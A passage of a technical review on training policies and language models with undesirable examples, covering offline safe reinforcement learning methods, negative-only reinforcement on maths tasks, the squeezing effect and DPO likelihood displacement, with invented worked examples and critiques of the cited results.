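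Most of the performance therefore came from imitation, and training on the undesirable runs as well improved it somewhat. This is the paper's most direct evidence that unsafe examples are useful, but it covers only three of the 38 tasks, and the HalfCheetahVelocity result suggests that the improvement is not universal.

The exact composition of the two classes seems to matter less. Gong and colleagues varied x with y fixed, and then y with x fixed, on AntCircle and mediummean. Varying y made little difference on either task. Increasing x on AntCircle lowered the cost without changing the reward, perhaps because the additional safe runs have lower returns and stay further from the limit. On mediummean, the reward was highest at x = 75%, by a small margin.

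They also varied the temperature α. Lowering it reduced the cost in AntCircle and CarPush1, and raising it reduced the reward on mediummean. The cost results fit the formula for the logistic loss. The formula raises the evidence for or against a trajectory to the power 1/α, so a lower temperature moves the policy further from its reference on the same data.

### Which way the balancing factor works

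Gong and colleagues tested four values of η on one task from each simulator. Each table cell again lists reward, then cost. CarPush1 is a SafetyGymnasium task in which a car robot pushes an object. The figures for mediummean are from the earlier version of the paper.

| η | AntCircle | CarPush1 | mediummean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.47 / 0.98 | 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.31 / 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 / 0.98 | 0.20 / 0.22 | 0.31 / 0.05 |
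| 1 | 0.46 / 1.18 | 0.16 / 0.29 | 0.30 / 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.46 / 0.92 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.24 / 0.06 |

In the later version, the reward on mediummean falls from 0.74 at the lowest η to 0.66 at the highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that reward falls as η rises while cost stays stable. They explain that a higher η reduces the weight on desirable trajectories, so the policy imitates them less strictly and instead explores how to avoid bad behaviour.

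This explanation contradicts the paper's definition. Since η = λ_d N_d / (λ_u N_u), a higher η means more weight on the desirable runs. In the invented SafetyGymnasium dataset, raising η from 0.5 to 2 raises λ_d from 0.67 to 0.89. Either the experiments used the inverse of the printed fraction, or the explanation is wrong.

The definition has some support, since Gong and colleagues say they adapted it from KTO, which puts the desirable class in the numerator of the same fraction. The reward results can also fit the definition, at least in CarPush1. There the undesirable class includes the slower half of the safe runs, so a higher η weakens the push away from slow behaviour, which could lower the reward. On mediummean the undesirable class contains only unsafe runs, so this explanation doesn't apply.

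The experiments with a single class favour the verbal explanation. Training only on undesirable runs gave very low reward, and training only on desirable ones gave high reward. If a higher η shifts weight towards the undesirable class, we would expect reward to fall as η rises. Under the printed definition, reward would fall as training moved closer to the desirable-only case. That could happen if a mixture does better than either extreme, but it is a less natural reading.

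The paper is also ambiguous about how to average the loss. The final loss averages over the whole dataset, while an earlier formula averages within each class and then applies the class weights. The earlier formula would correct for class size twice. In the SafetyGymnasium example, it would give the desirable class twice as much total weight as the undesirable class, while the final loss gives it half as much.

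The paper doesn't link to any code that could settle these questions. The April version, released eight days after the conference proceedings, still has both the definition and the explanation. Anyone who reimplements TraC should therefore compute the total weight of each class directly.

TraC's success means different things under the two readings. The BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive experiments use η = 0.25. The fraction as printed then gives the bad runs four times the total weight of the good ones, so TraC's success would show that a policy can tolerate a heavy penalty if a sigmoid limits it. If the fraction is inverted, the good runs have four times the weight, and TraC is closer to selective imitation with a light penalty. In the four-action example, a good-to-bad ratio of 1/4 sent 61% of the probability to the unlogged action D, while a ratio of 4 gave almost the same policy as copying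 the good recordings.

That example exaggerates the difference for long runs, because each of its trajectories has only one action, so the whole effect falls on that action. Under the logistic loss, raising η from 0.25 to 2 changes the ideal score of every trajectory by log 8, or about 2.1. In a long run with γ = 0.99, the discounted step weights add up to nearly 100. Spreading the change evenly over the run then alters the probability of each recorded action by only about 11% with α = 0.2, and by about 23% with α = 0.1, the value used for CarPush1. This may be why η had so little effect on AntCircle and more on CarPush1.

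Much of the variation in the table could also be chance. In the April version, AntCircle has a cost of 0.91 with a spread of ±0.39, and mediummean has a reward of 0.74 with a spread of ±0.12. Part of that spread presumably comes from the three cost limits rather than the seeds. If the spread is the standard deviation over nine runs, the jump in AntCircle's cost from 0.98 to 1.18 is about as large as the typical error in a difference between two such averages, and the fall of 0.08 in mediummean's reward is about 1.4 times the typical error. AntCircle's cost also drops to its lowest value at η = 2, so the result above the limit at η = 1 isn't part of a trend.

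CarPush1's fall from 0.21 to 0.14 looks more like a real effect, since the reward drops at every step, but the sweep over δ is a reason for caution. When Gong and colleagues set δ to 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, CarPush1's rewards were 0.18, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.14. They describe TraC as insensitive to δ even though the last drop is nearly as large as the whole effect of η, so by the same standard they could have called it insensitive to η.

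### Removing the reference policy

Gong and colleagues tested two ways of training without a good reference on the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks. They either skipped the initial cloning or replaced the reference with a uniform distribution, which gives every action the same probability.

| Task | TraC | No initial cloning | Uniform reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntCircle | 0.47 / 0.98 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 4.73 |
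| AntRun | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.11 / 0.10 | 0.66 / 0.59 |
| BallCircle | 0.68 / 0.59 | 0.02 / 6.68 | 0.67 / 0.66 |
| BallRun | 0.27 / 0.47 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.27 / 0.49 |
| CarCircle | 0.64 / 0.76 | −0.01 / 3.81 | 0.61 / 0.81 |
| CarRun | 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.66 / 2.62 | 0.97 / 0.00 |
| DroneCircle | 0.60 / 0.67 | −0.27 / 1.79 | 0.60 / 0.61 |
| DroneRun | 0.55 / 0.01 | 0.16 / 6.53 | 0.55 / 0.01 |
| Average | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.12 / 2.71 | 0.61 / 0.99 |

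Without the initial cloning, the method mostly fails. AntCircle has the lowest cost in that column, at zero, but its reward is also zero.

Gong and colleagues take this as evidence that the reference policy is crucial. But the uniform reference left the average reward at 0.61, and although it raised the average cost to 0.99, the rise comes entirely from AntCircle. On the other seven tasks, the average cost is 0.45 with either reference, so a clone of the data was hardly better as a reference than a constant.

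The two results are compatible if cloning matters mainly as a starting point. In the standard procedure, the cloned policy is both the reference and the initial policy, so skipping cloning removes both. Using a uniform reference may have removed only the cloned reference, although it is unclear from the description whether the policy still started from the clone. If it did, most of the benefit of cloning in BulletSafetyGym comes from starting near the recorded behaviour.

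A bad reference might also do harm, because the score measures improvement over it. A randomly initialised network is far from every recorded action, in both good and bad runs. As the policy learns basic skills, such as keeping a drone in the air, it gets closer to the actions in both classes. This also raises the scores of the undesirable runs, which the loss penalises. A uniform distribution causes less of this problem because it doesn't favour any particular wrong action.

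AntCircle remains an exception. Gong and colleagues attribute its high cost to distribution drift, in which a policy with an uninformative reference moves away from the recorded data. But the policy's reward of 0.55 and cost of 4.73 are close to the 0.58 and 4.90 from cloning the entire dataset. The policy may have ended up near ordinary recorded behaviour, with the safety labels having little effect, though this is hard to tell from one such task.

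### Later results on the same benchmark

Changing the cost limit after deploying a TraC policy requires a new split and new training. Guo et al. (2025) address this in *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* by learning how the distribution of states and actions changes with the limit, so that policies can adapt to different limits. They report that the method significantly outperforms existing ones on DSRL.

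Boundary-to-Region (B2R), another later method, uses no unsafe runs. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from the kind of model that CDT uses. At every step, the model receives the return it should still earn and the cost it may still incur, and it predicts the next action by imitation. To keep the cost under 40 at deployment, a user enters 40 as the initial cost budget. The model has learned what to do with that budget mainly from runs that cost about 40. These runs may be rare, and they lie at the limit, where a small error makes a run unsafe.

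Su and colleagues deal with this by changing the recorded budgets. They delete every run whose cost C(τ) exceeds the limit κ, then add κ − C(τ) to the budget at every step of each remaining run, leaving the states and actions unchanged. Under a limit of 40, a run with a cost of 15 gets 25 added at every step, so its budget starts at 40 and ends at 25. All safe runs now start with the same budget, and the model learns to associate a budget of 40 with the whole range of safe behaviour.

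A simplified driving task that rewards speed but penalises any speed above 10 illustrates the difference. A policy trained only on runs at exactly 10 kept overcorrecting and often broke the limit, while one trained on all the safe runs drove smoothly and stayed comfortably below it. This supports the suspicion that TraC's preference for high-return safe runs hurt its performance in the speed tasks, although nobody has tested that directly.

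On the full benchmark, B2R stayed within the cost limit on 35 of the 38 tasks, compared with 34 for TraC. A one-task difference is too small to rank them, since TraC's average cost was 0.98 on both AntCircle and HopperVelocity, and a slightly worse run would have changed its count. B2R's result shows that a method can be about as safe as TraC on this benchmark without ever pushing the policy away from a bad example.

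Su and colleagues criticise TraC for discarding large parts of the data. But in the invented dataset with 400 safe runs out of 1,000, TraC would use between 700 and 1,000 runs, depending on the simulator, while B2R would use 400. The criticism is fairer for the safe runs, because TraC leaves out three quarters of them in MetaDrive and B2R keeps them all.

The comparison still can't isolate the value of the unsafe runs, because the two policies are built differently. TraC's policy is a small network with two hidden layers that takes only the current state as input. B2R uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and its input also includes recent states and actions and a target return. Setting a high target return is another way to avoid slow behaviour without putting negative weight on slow runs.

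## Where the removed probability goes

The weight on a bad trajectory sets how hard training pushes the policy away from it, but not where the removed probability goes. In a language model, it could go to any other text the model can write. Which texts gain depends mostly on how probable they already were. When training compares pairs of responses, it also depends on which responses have similar representations inside the network.

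### The effect of one penalty

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, work out how a single token of a response changes the model. Let y be the token that the model wrote and v any other token it could have written at that point. If the response was correct, training changes the logits in proportion to

π_y (1 − π_y) for y, and −π_y π_v for each v.

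Rewarding y therefore lowers every alternative, including those that would also have led to a correct answer. If the response was wrong, the signs reverse. These are the same softmax gradients as in the four-action example, multiplied by π_y because Zhu and colleagues differentiate the probability instead of its logarithm.

The likelier an alternative token already is, the more its logit rises, so the most likely alternative gains more than its proportional share of the freed probability. The alternatives would split the freed probability in proportion to their existing probabilities if all their logits rose equally.

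Suppose a model responds to a dangerous request in one of four ways. Training takes one step of size 1 on the log-probability of the most common harmful answer, X, with a weight of −1. The table shows the result for two models that differ only in their second most common response.

| Response | Second choice is a refusal | Second choice is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer X | 50% → 32% | 50% → 32% |
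| Refusal | 30% → 43% | 15% → 19% |
| Harmful answer Y | 15% → 19% | 30% → 43% |
| Unrelated text | 5% → 6% | 5% → 6% |

In both models, the second choice gains 76% of the probability that X loses, although it held only 60% of the probability outside X. The total probability of harmful answers falls from 65% to 51% in the model whose second choice is a refusal, but only from 80% to 76% in the model whose second choice is Y.

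With a fixed dataset that contains X but not Y, training can repeat this step indefinitely. The model whose second choice was a refusal ends up always refusing, and the other always gives answer Y, so its share of harmful responses rises from 80% to 100%. Training on fresh responses would correct this, because the model would soon produce Y and be penalized for it. *Gradient Coupling* (2025) analyses a similar case for agents with three possible actions and notes that a negative update on one action may make a mistake more likely.

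Penalising a response that is already rare can also make a good response less likely. Suppose that two good responses have probabilities of 70% and 29%, and a bad one has 1%. The same training step lowers the bad response to 0.2%, but it also moves the good ones to 78% and 22%. The less common good response loses more than seven points, while the bad one loses less than one. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and proves that the most likely of the other outputs always gains probability. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as a rich-get-richer process that takes probability away from valid but less common lines of reasoning.

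A taper largely prevents this, because it multiplies the push by the bad response's probability of 1%, which makes the whole step negligible. Fresh sampling has the same effect on average, because the model produces the bad response only once in a hundred attempts.

### Training on errors alone

If penalties only shift probability toward responses the model already finds likely, then a model with good alternatives should improve from penalties alone. Zhu and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 MATH problems. Each model generated eight responses per problem, and a program checked the answers. One version of the training used only the correct responses, with a reward of 1, and another used only the wrong ones, with a reward of −1.

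They measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k responses is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and Pass@256 indicates how many problems the model can solve given many attempts. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in per cent. The last row shows results for a weighted combination of the two kinds of training, explained below.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
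|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 22.2 | 46.7 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 21.7 | 43.3 |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 29.3 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 28.4 | 50.0 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 29.7 | 56.7 |

Training only on correct responses made the model more accurate on its first attempt but less likely to solve a problem when given many attempts. Zhu and colleagues say it falls below the untrained model when k, the number of attempts, exceeds 8, but their figures show this starting at k = 4 on MATH, 8 on AMC23 and 16 on AIME 2025. Training only on wrong responses raised accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, and the resulting model did not fall below the untrained one at any k. The AIME differences at k = 256 are smaller than they look, since the test has 30 problems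 and the step from 46.7% to 53.3% is two of them.

Qwen3-4B has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode off, so it was known to be capable of better answers than it was giving. On MATH, training on errors alone brought it to 94.0% at k = 1 and 98.0% at k = 64, close to the results for GRPO (93.9% and 98.2%) and for the thinking mode itself (94.5% and 97.8%). Training on correct responses alone brought no improvement, because it reinforced the way the model was already answering. Penalising errors shifted probability to better ways of answering that the model already had.

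### Why the two kinds of training differ

The result is puzzling because both kinds of training would move the model in the same direction if the data were perfectly fresh and the samples unlimited.

The difference must come from how real training departs from that ideal. Zhu and colleagues took several update steps on each batch, so the later steps used responses from a slightly older policy, and they divided each response's loss by its length. Chance also matters when there are only eight responses per problem. Training on correct responses raises the probability of the solutions that happened to be sampled and lowers that of equally good ones that weren't, so the sampled ones appear more often in the next batch. Penalizing an error that happened to be sampled instead makes it less likely to appear again. This chance effect probably explains part of the loss of variety under positive training,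 although the experiment doesn't separate it from the other causes.

As this account predicts, the entropy of the model's outputs fell quickly when it trained only on correct responses and stayed near its original level when it trained only on wrong ones. An entropy bonus, a common way to keep outputs varied, is cruder than training on wrong responses. Zhu and colleagues show that it lowers the probability of any unusually likely token, even a correct one, and raises the probability of implausible tokens because they are implausible.

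*Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an artificial task in which six sequences of three actions earn a reward. GRPO settled on one of the six. Adding an entropy bonus preserved all six but also spread probability over useless actions, and accuracy was only 48%. The paper's method spreads positive updates over only the most likely actions and adds an extra penalty when the most likely one is wrong. It kept all six sequences with 100% accuracy.

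### Giving errors ten times the weight

Zhu and colleagues also combined the two kinds of training in a method they call Weighted-REINFORCE, which maximises

λ · P(correct) − P(wrong), with λ = 0.1.

A wrong response has ten times the weight of a correct one. On MATH, the combination tied with PPO for the best accuracy at k = 1 (76.6%) and matched or beat every other method up to k = 64. On AIME 2025, it was best or tied for best at every k except 1.

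Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) reran this method on the same model in *AGPO* and also tested it with equal weights. On MATH, equal weights gave 74.1% at k = 1 and 92.3% at k = 256, while Weighted-REINFORCE gave 76.3% and 96.6%. Weighted-REINFORCE had a smaller advantage over GRPO. On the Olympiad and AIME 2024 problems, it was slightly behind GRPO at k = 1, but at k = 256 it was ahead by 3.1 points on Olympiad and 0.2 on AIME 2024.

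These weights seem to contradict the advice to keep the baseline below the average reward. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, weights of 0.1 and −1 correspond to a baseline of about 0.91. If 60% of responses are correct, the negative-to-positive ratio ρ is 6.7, well within the range where training on a fixed dataset has no stable resting point. In the experiments with Asymmetric REINFORCE, even a baseline equal to the average led to collapse.

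But those experiments used mostly outdated responses, whereas Zhu and colleagues generated new ones after every batch. Each error was therefore penalized only while the model still made it, and when probability moved to a different error, that error appeared in the next batch and was penalized too. Training on logged failures can keep penalizing an error the model no longer makes, and it misses new errors that aren't in the log.

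Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined noticeably when training on errors alone continued for hundreds of steps, even though the errors were freshly sampled. Weighted-REINFORCE did not have this problem, so even a small positive weight on correct trajectories apparently helps keep the model from drifting.

### Models without a good second choice

Whether training on errors alone works depends on the model. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on only correct or only incorrect responses improved the training reward, but less than using both. On a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, training on either kind alone damaged the model's reasoning.

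When trained only on correct responses, Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess answers without working them out. Training only on wrong responses made its reward fluctuate without steady progress, and the model eventually produced garbled characters. Tang and colleagues explain that the penalties kept moving probability from likely tokens to all the others, most of which are irrelevant at any given point. Like the unlogged action D, garbled text had no support in the data and gained probability only because the alternatives lost it.

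This seems to conflict with the squeezing effect, in which penalties concentrate probability on the most likely token. Peng and colleagues resolve the conflict by distinguishing which token is penalised. Penalising the most likely token flattens the distribution, while penalising any other token mostly benefits the most likely one. Tang and colleagues saw both effects when they multiplied the weights of selected tokens in wrong responses by five. Outputs stayed more varied when the extra weight was on the most probable tokens and became less varied when it was on the least probable ones. Which effect dominates depends on how often the model's most likely token is wrong, which may be why a strong maths model benefits from penalties that ruin a weaker one.

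Xu and colleagues similarly describe penalties as pruning, which can reveal a correct answer only if the model can already produce one. *ExPO* (2025) states a stricter condition, that penalties alone are ineffective unless the model already gives correct outputs a high probability. For safety, the equivalent condition is that the most likely alternative to a harmful response is a safe one, which success on maths problems doesn't establish.

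### Which errors teach most

Wrong answers that are nearly right carry different information from absurd ones. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, compared the two kinds on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. They trained one copy of Mistral 7B to imitate correct answers and another to imitate wrong ones. To answer a question, they subtracted each option's log-likelihood under the second copy from its log-likelihood under the first, and chose the option with the largest difference.

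The copy trained on correct answers scored 66% by itself, and the pair scored 81%. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of correct answers added less than one. Wrong options from the same question helped most, those from other questions helped less, and sentences from an unrelated test helped least, although even those brought the pair to about 70%.

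Hamdan and Yuret found that imitating correct answers made those answers more likely but hardly lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones. If a plausible error stays almost as likely as the correct answer after positive training, an explicit example of the error gives the model information that more correct answers don't.

However, the method never directly trains either copy to make an answer less likely. Both copies learn by ordinary imitation with positive weights, and the subtraction happens only when the pair scores a short list of options. Hamdan and Yuret note that the pair cannot easily generate text. Their result shows that near misses are informative, but it doesn't show what a negative weight on a near miss would do to a policy that generates text freely.

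Di, Han and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*. They trained a separate model by rewarding it for solutions with sound formatting and coherent reasoning but a wrong final answer. They then used these solutions as the rejected responses in DPO, with each target model's own correct solutions as the preferred ones. The target models had already gone through reinforcement learning. The table shows the average score over seven benchmarks.

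| Further training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.43 | 32.14 | 24.53 |
| DPO with ordinary wrong solutions | 38.86 | 28.28 | 24.01 |
| DPO with plausible wrong solutions | 39.89 | 32.69 | 24.77 |

Using plausible errors as negative examples gave better results than using ordinary ones in all three models, by 0.8 to 4.4 points. But the gain over no further training was only about half a point or less, so the main finding is that poor negative examples do harm. The ordinary errors were mostly obvious breaks in logic, while the plausible ones tended to be false facts or misapplied theorems inside an orderly argument.

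The arithmetic of the softmax suggests that penalising near misses is more useful than penalising obvious errors. An obvious error is usually improbable already, so penalising it does little except squeeze the remaining distribution. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, also traces this squeezing effect to "easy negatives". A near miss still has probability to lose, and much of it can go to the correct answer it resembles.

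### When preferring one refusal to another weakens refusal

DPO can make even the preferred response less likely, for example when the rejected response is a near miss that resembles it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

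Earlier researchers had blamed the fall in the preferred answer's probability on limited model capacity, long responses or large datasets. Razin and colleagues ruled these out as necessary causes by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" became more likely.

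The softmax alone cannot make the preferred answer lose probability. If every answer had its own independent logit, DPO would raise the preferred logit, lower the rejected one by the same amount and leave the rest alone, so the preferred answer would always gain. In a real model, the logits are linked. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and each token's logit depends on how well its own list of numbers matches that embedding. Training to prefer one token moves the hidden embedding in the direction from the rejected token to the preferred one, which also raises the logit of any other token that lies in that direction.

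An invented example with one number per token shows how this can reverse a meaning. The number measures agreement and is −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". The direction from "Never" to "No" is therefore towards agreement. Moving the hidden embedding one unit in that direction changes the logits by −2, −1 and +1, respectively. If the probabilities start at 10% for "Never", 85% for "No" and 5% for "Yes", they change as follows.

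| Movement | Never | No | Yes | Ratio of No to Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 85% | 5% | 8.5 |
| 1 | 3% | 68% | 29% | 23 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 24% | 76% | 63 |

The DPO loss improves at every step because it depends only on the last column. A real model has thousands of such numbers, and training also adjusts the tokens' own lists of numbers, which helps the preferred token. Still, the closer the two answers are, the less the direction between them points towards the preferred one.

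Razin and colleagues then tried to train models to refuse unsafe requests from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two responses per request, and a judge marked refusals as preferable. If both responses were of the same type, another model broke the tie. The starting models were already fairly safe, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the requests. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B. The rates fell similarly on requests held out from training.

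The models generated the responses themselves, but DPO trained on a fixed set of them. For most requests, that set contained no harmful answer, so the loss did not penalise the harmful answers that replaced the refusals.

To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues scored each one by the similarity of its hidden embeddings. Add up the embeddings along the preferred response to get H⁺, and along the rejected one to get H⁻. The score is

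⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²,

where the first term measures how far the two sums point the same way and the second subtracts the squared length of H⁺. In separate tests on general preference data, the pairs with the highest scores caused the largest falls in the preferred response, and those with the lowest scores made it more likely. Counting how many characters differ between the two texts did not predict the effect.

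Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% of pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Adding a term that imitates the preferred response also kept refusal rates from falling, though it raised them less than filtering did.

These were small models from 2024, and the experiment used a dataset that made the failure more likely. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that displacement tends to hurt in maths because few responses are correct, so the lost probability is unlikely to go to a correct one.

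Filtering out similar pairs also conflicts with the evidence on near misses. How the two responses differ may partly explain this conflict. A near miss in maths differs from the correct solution in the one respect that matters, whereas two refusals differ only in wording. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) argues for keeping difficult pairs in an ordered curriculum rather than discarding them. It reports better results on Llama 3 8B than two earlier remedies that change the DPO loss.

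### Weakening the rejected term

Another remedy keeps all the pairs and reduces the weight of the rejected response. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply its log ratio in the DPO loss by a factor f slightly below 1. Leaving the reference policy aside, the quantity that training increases becomes

log π(y_w) − f log π(y_l) = f [log π(y_w) − log π(y_l)] + (1 − f) log π(y_w).

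The right-hand side is ordinary DPO weighted by f plus behaviour cloning on the preferred response weighted by 1 − f. Lowering the baseline in Asymmetric REINFORCE also added a cloning term, but over all the data rather than only the preferred responses.

The factor f is also the negative-to-positive ratio ρ within each pair, which is 1 in ordinary DPO. Yang and colleagues tried f = 1.05 on Llama 3 8B, and the model quickly started producing unreadable text. They attribute this to the similarity of the paired responses. It is also consistent with the instability of signed weights when ρ exceeds 1.

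With f below 1, the preferred response can become more likely than under DPO, but the gap between the two responses is smaller. Yang and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, both differences from DPO are proportional to 1 − f after one training step. Their signs depend on the data. In a public preference dataset, the signs matched a more likely preferred response for 71% of the pairs and a smaller gap for 82%.

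At f = 0.95, the perplexity of the preferred responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 under DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, so the mean was about 22% instead of 5%. The model still ranked the preferred response above the rejected one almost as often as under DPO. At f = 0.5, the training was closer to imitation, and the model became worse at distinguishing preferred responses from rejected ones.

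The effect on the quality of the model's own answers was less clear. On MT-Bench, where another model grades answers out of ten, DPO scored 6.51 with Llama 3 8B and 6.88 with Qwen 2 7B. Yang and colleagues tried 16 versions of their method on each model, some with f changing during training. Seven versions beat DPO on Llama and three did on Qwen, while a constant f of 0.5 was worse than DPO on both. The best versions scored 6.74 and 7.04, but the best of 16 attempts would often beat DPO by chance.

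A later test was less favourable. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained a model with 410 million parameters and measured how the log-probabilities of several kinds of response changed.

| Method | Preferred response | Gap to rejected response | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | +14.5 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | +14.8 | −25.1 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.2 | +8.5 | −1.4 |

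A change of −11.9 means the preferred response became about 150,000 times less likely. Under DPO, the model's most likely output gained 5.9 units while the preferred, rejected and unrelated responses all lost. This is the squeezing effect at the level of whole responses. DPO-Shift hardly changed this. Mouiche and Bahi trained for five or six passes over the data, while Yang and colleagues trained for one, so a factor close to 1 may have been too weak for the longer training.

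Gate-DPO, proposed by Mouiche and Bahi, multiplies the rejected term in the DPO loss by a gate that closes as the rejected response becomes less likely, so the push against that response tapers off. The gate is almost fully open when the rejected response's tokens have an average probability of 20%, half open at 10% and nearly closed close to zero. This made the gap between the preferred and rejected responses about 40% smaller, but it kept the preferred response from becoming less likely. The comparison suggests that the timing of the push matters more than a small uniform reduction, at least for a model this small.

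## Which part of a bad trajectory the penalty falls on

When a drive ends in a collision, one turn out of several hundred steps may have caused it. A label for the whole trajectory gives every step the same weight, so a negative weight pushes the policy away from the sensible steps as hard as from the turn that caused the collision. Working out which steps are to blame is known as the credit assignment problem. Good trajectories partly solve it, because they contain many of the same harmless steps and their positive weights offset some of the penalty on those steps.

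### A ten-step drive

Suppose a dataset holds 100 drives along one route, each with ten steps. The drives differ only at steps 3 and 7. At step 3 the driver picks a lane, which doesn't affect safety. At step 7 the driver runs a red light in 40 of the drives, which are undesirable, and stops in the other 60, which are desirable. The drivers who run the light tend to pick the left lane. Each desirable drive has weight 1, and each undesirable drive has weight −k. The table shows the net weight of each action.

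| Action | Desirable drives | Undesirable drives | k = 0.25 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight ordinary steps | 60 | 40 | +50 | +20 | −20 |
| Left lane | 10 | 30 | +2.5 | −20 | −50 |
| Right lane | 50 | 10 | +47.5 | +40 | +30 |
| Running the light | 0 | 40 | −10 | −40 | −80 |
| Stopping | 60 | 0 | +60 | +60 | +60 |

At k = 1, the good drives outweigh the penalty on the ordinary steps, so the policy still learns those steps, but with only a third of the weight they would have if training ignored the bad drives. No good drive runs the light, so that action gets the full −40 penalty. The policy therefore learns to stop at the light, even though nobody marked step 7 as the harmful one.

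At k = 1.5, the updates from ordinary steps cancel completely, and the policy learns nothing about ordinary driving. When k is higher, training lowers the probability of the only action recorded in those states and shifts it to actions that were never logged.

The left lane is harmless too, but its net weight turns negative once k exceeds 1/3. At k = 0.25, the policy chooses it 5% of the time, compared with 40% in the data, and at k = 1 it never chooses it. Avoiding the left lane does no harm on this route, but it could on a road where the right lane is blocked. Recordings of safe drives in the left lane would help, but more recordings of the same drivers wouldn't, because they would show the same pattern.

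How much of the penalty cancels also depends on how well the network generalises from one step to similar ones, because steps in different trajectories are rarely identical. Traffic never repeats exactly, and two long responses from a language model rarely share more than their opening words.

A taper on whole trajectories, like TOPR's, can protect the harmless steps. Suppose k = 2 and training has made running the light 100 times less likely without changing the other steps. Each whole bad drive is then 100 times less likely, so its weight shrinks from −2 to −0.02, and the net weight of an ordinary step rises from −20 to about +59. This protection works only if the harmful step becomes rare before the policy has unlearned much of its ordinary driving.

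### Learning risk scores for single steps

Another approach is to train a separate model to predict which steps are risky. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) does this for cases where people only approve or reject whole runs and nobody can write down the cost function or its limit. The model gives each step a factor, and the product of the factors up to any point is the predicted probability that the run has not yet broken the rule. If nine steps have a factor of 0.99 and one has 0.2, the run's predicted chance of being safe is 18%, and nearly all of the drop comes from the step with the 0.2 factor. The *TraCeS* code released by siowmeng can train this model on DSRL recordings, but it then trains the policy on fresh trajectories.

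*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) also trains the policy from recordings. It starts with 50 non-preferred trajectories, which have high return but break the safety limit, and 200 unlabelled ones, some safe and some not. The data contains no rewards or costs.

They use multiple instance learning, in which labels exist only for groups of examples, called bags. A network gives each step an estimated cost c(s,a) between 0 and 1, and the score S of a bag of K trajectories is their average discounted total cost. Training repeatedly draws one bag from the non-preferred runs and one from the unlabelled runs, and minimises

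−log σ(S_non-preferred − S_unlabelled).

Unlabelled runs are grouped into bags because a single one may be just as bad as a non-preferred run. If a share α of the unlabelled runs is safe, a bag of K runs contains at least one safe run with probability 1 − (1 − α)^K. For α = 10%, this probability is 10% with one run per bag, 57% with eight, and almost 100% with 128, the size that Burnwal and colleagues used. On a swimming task, larger bags gave a safer policy up to a point. On a navigation task, bags of one and eight gave marginally safer policies, which the formula doesn't predict.

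The loss contains only total costs, but training on it still assigns different costs to different steps. Raising the estimated cost of a step that is equally common in both kinds of bag raises both scores equally and doesn't lower the loss, while raising the cost of a step that is more common in the non-preferred runs does. This is the same cancellation as in the ten-step drive, and it has the same weakness, since the left lane would also get a high risk score.

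The policy then clones the unlabelled runs with weights

w(τ) = exp(−Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) / β), with β = 0.5.

Each extra unit of estimated cost divides the weight by about 7.4. No weight is negative, so SafeMIL copies risky runs less but never pushes the policy away from them.

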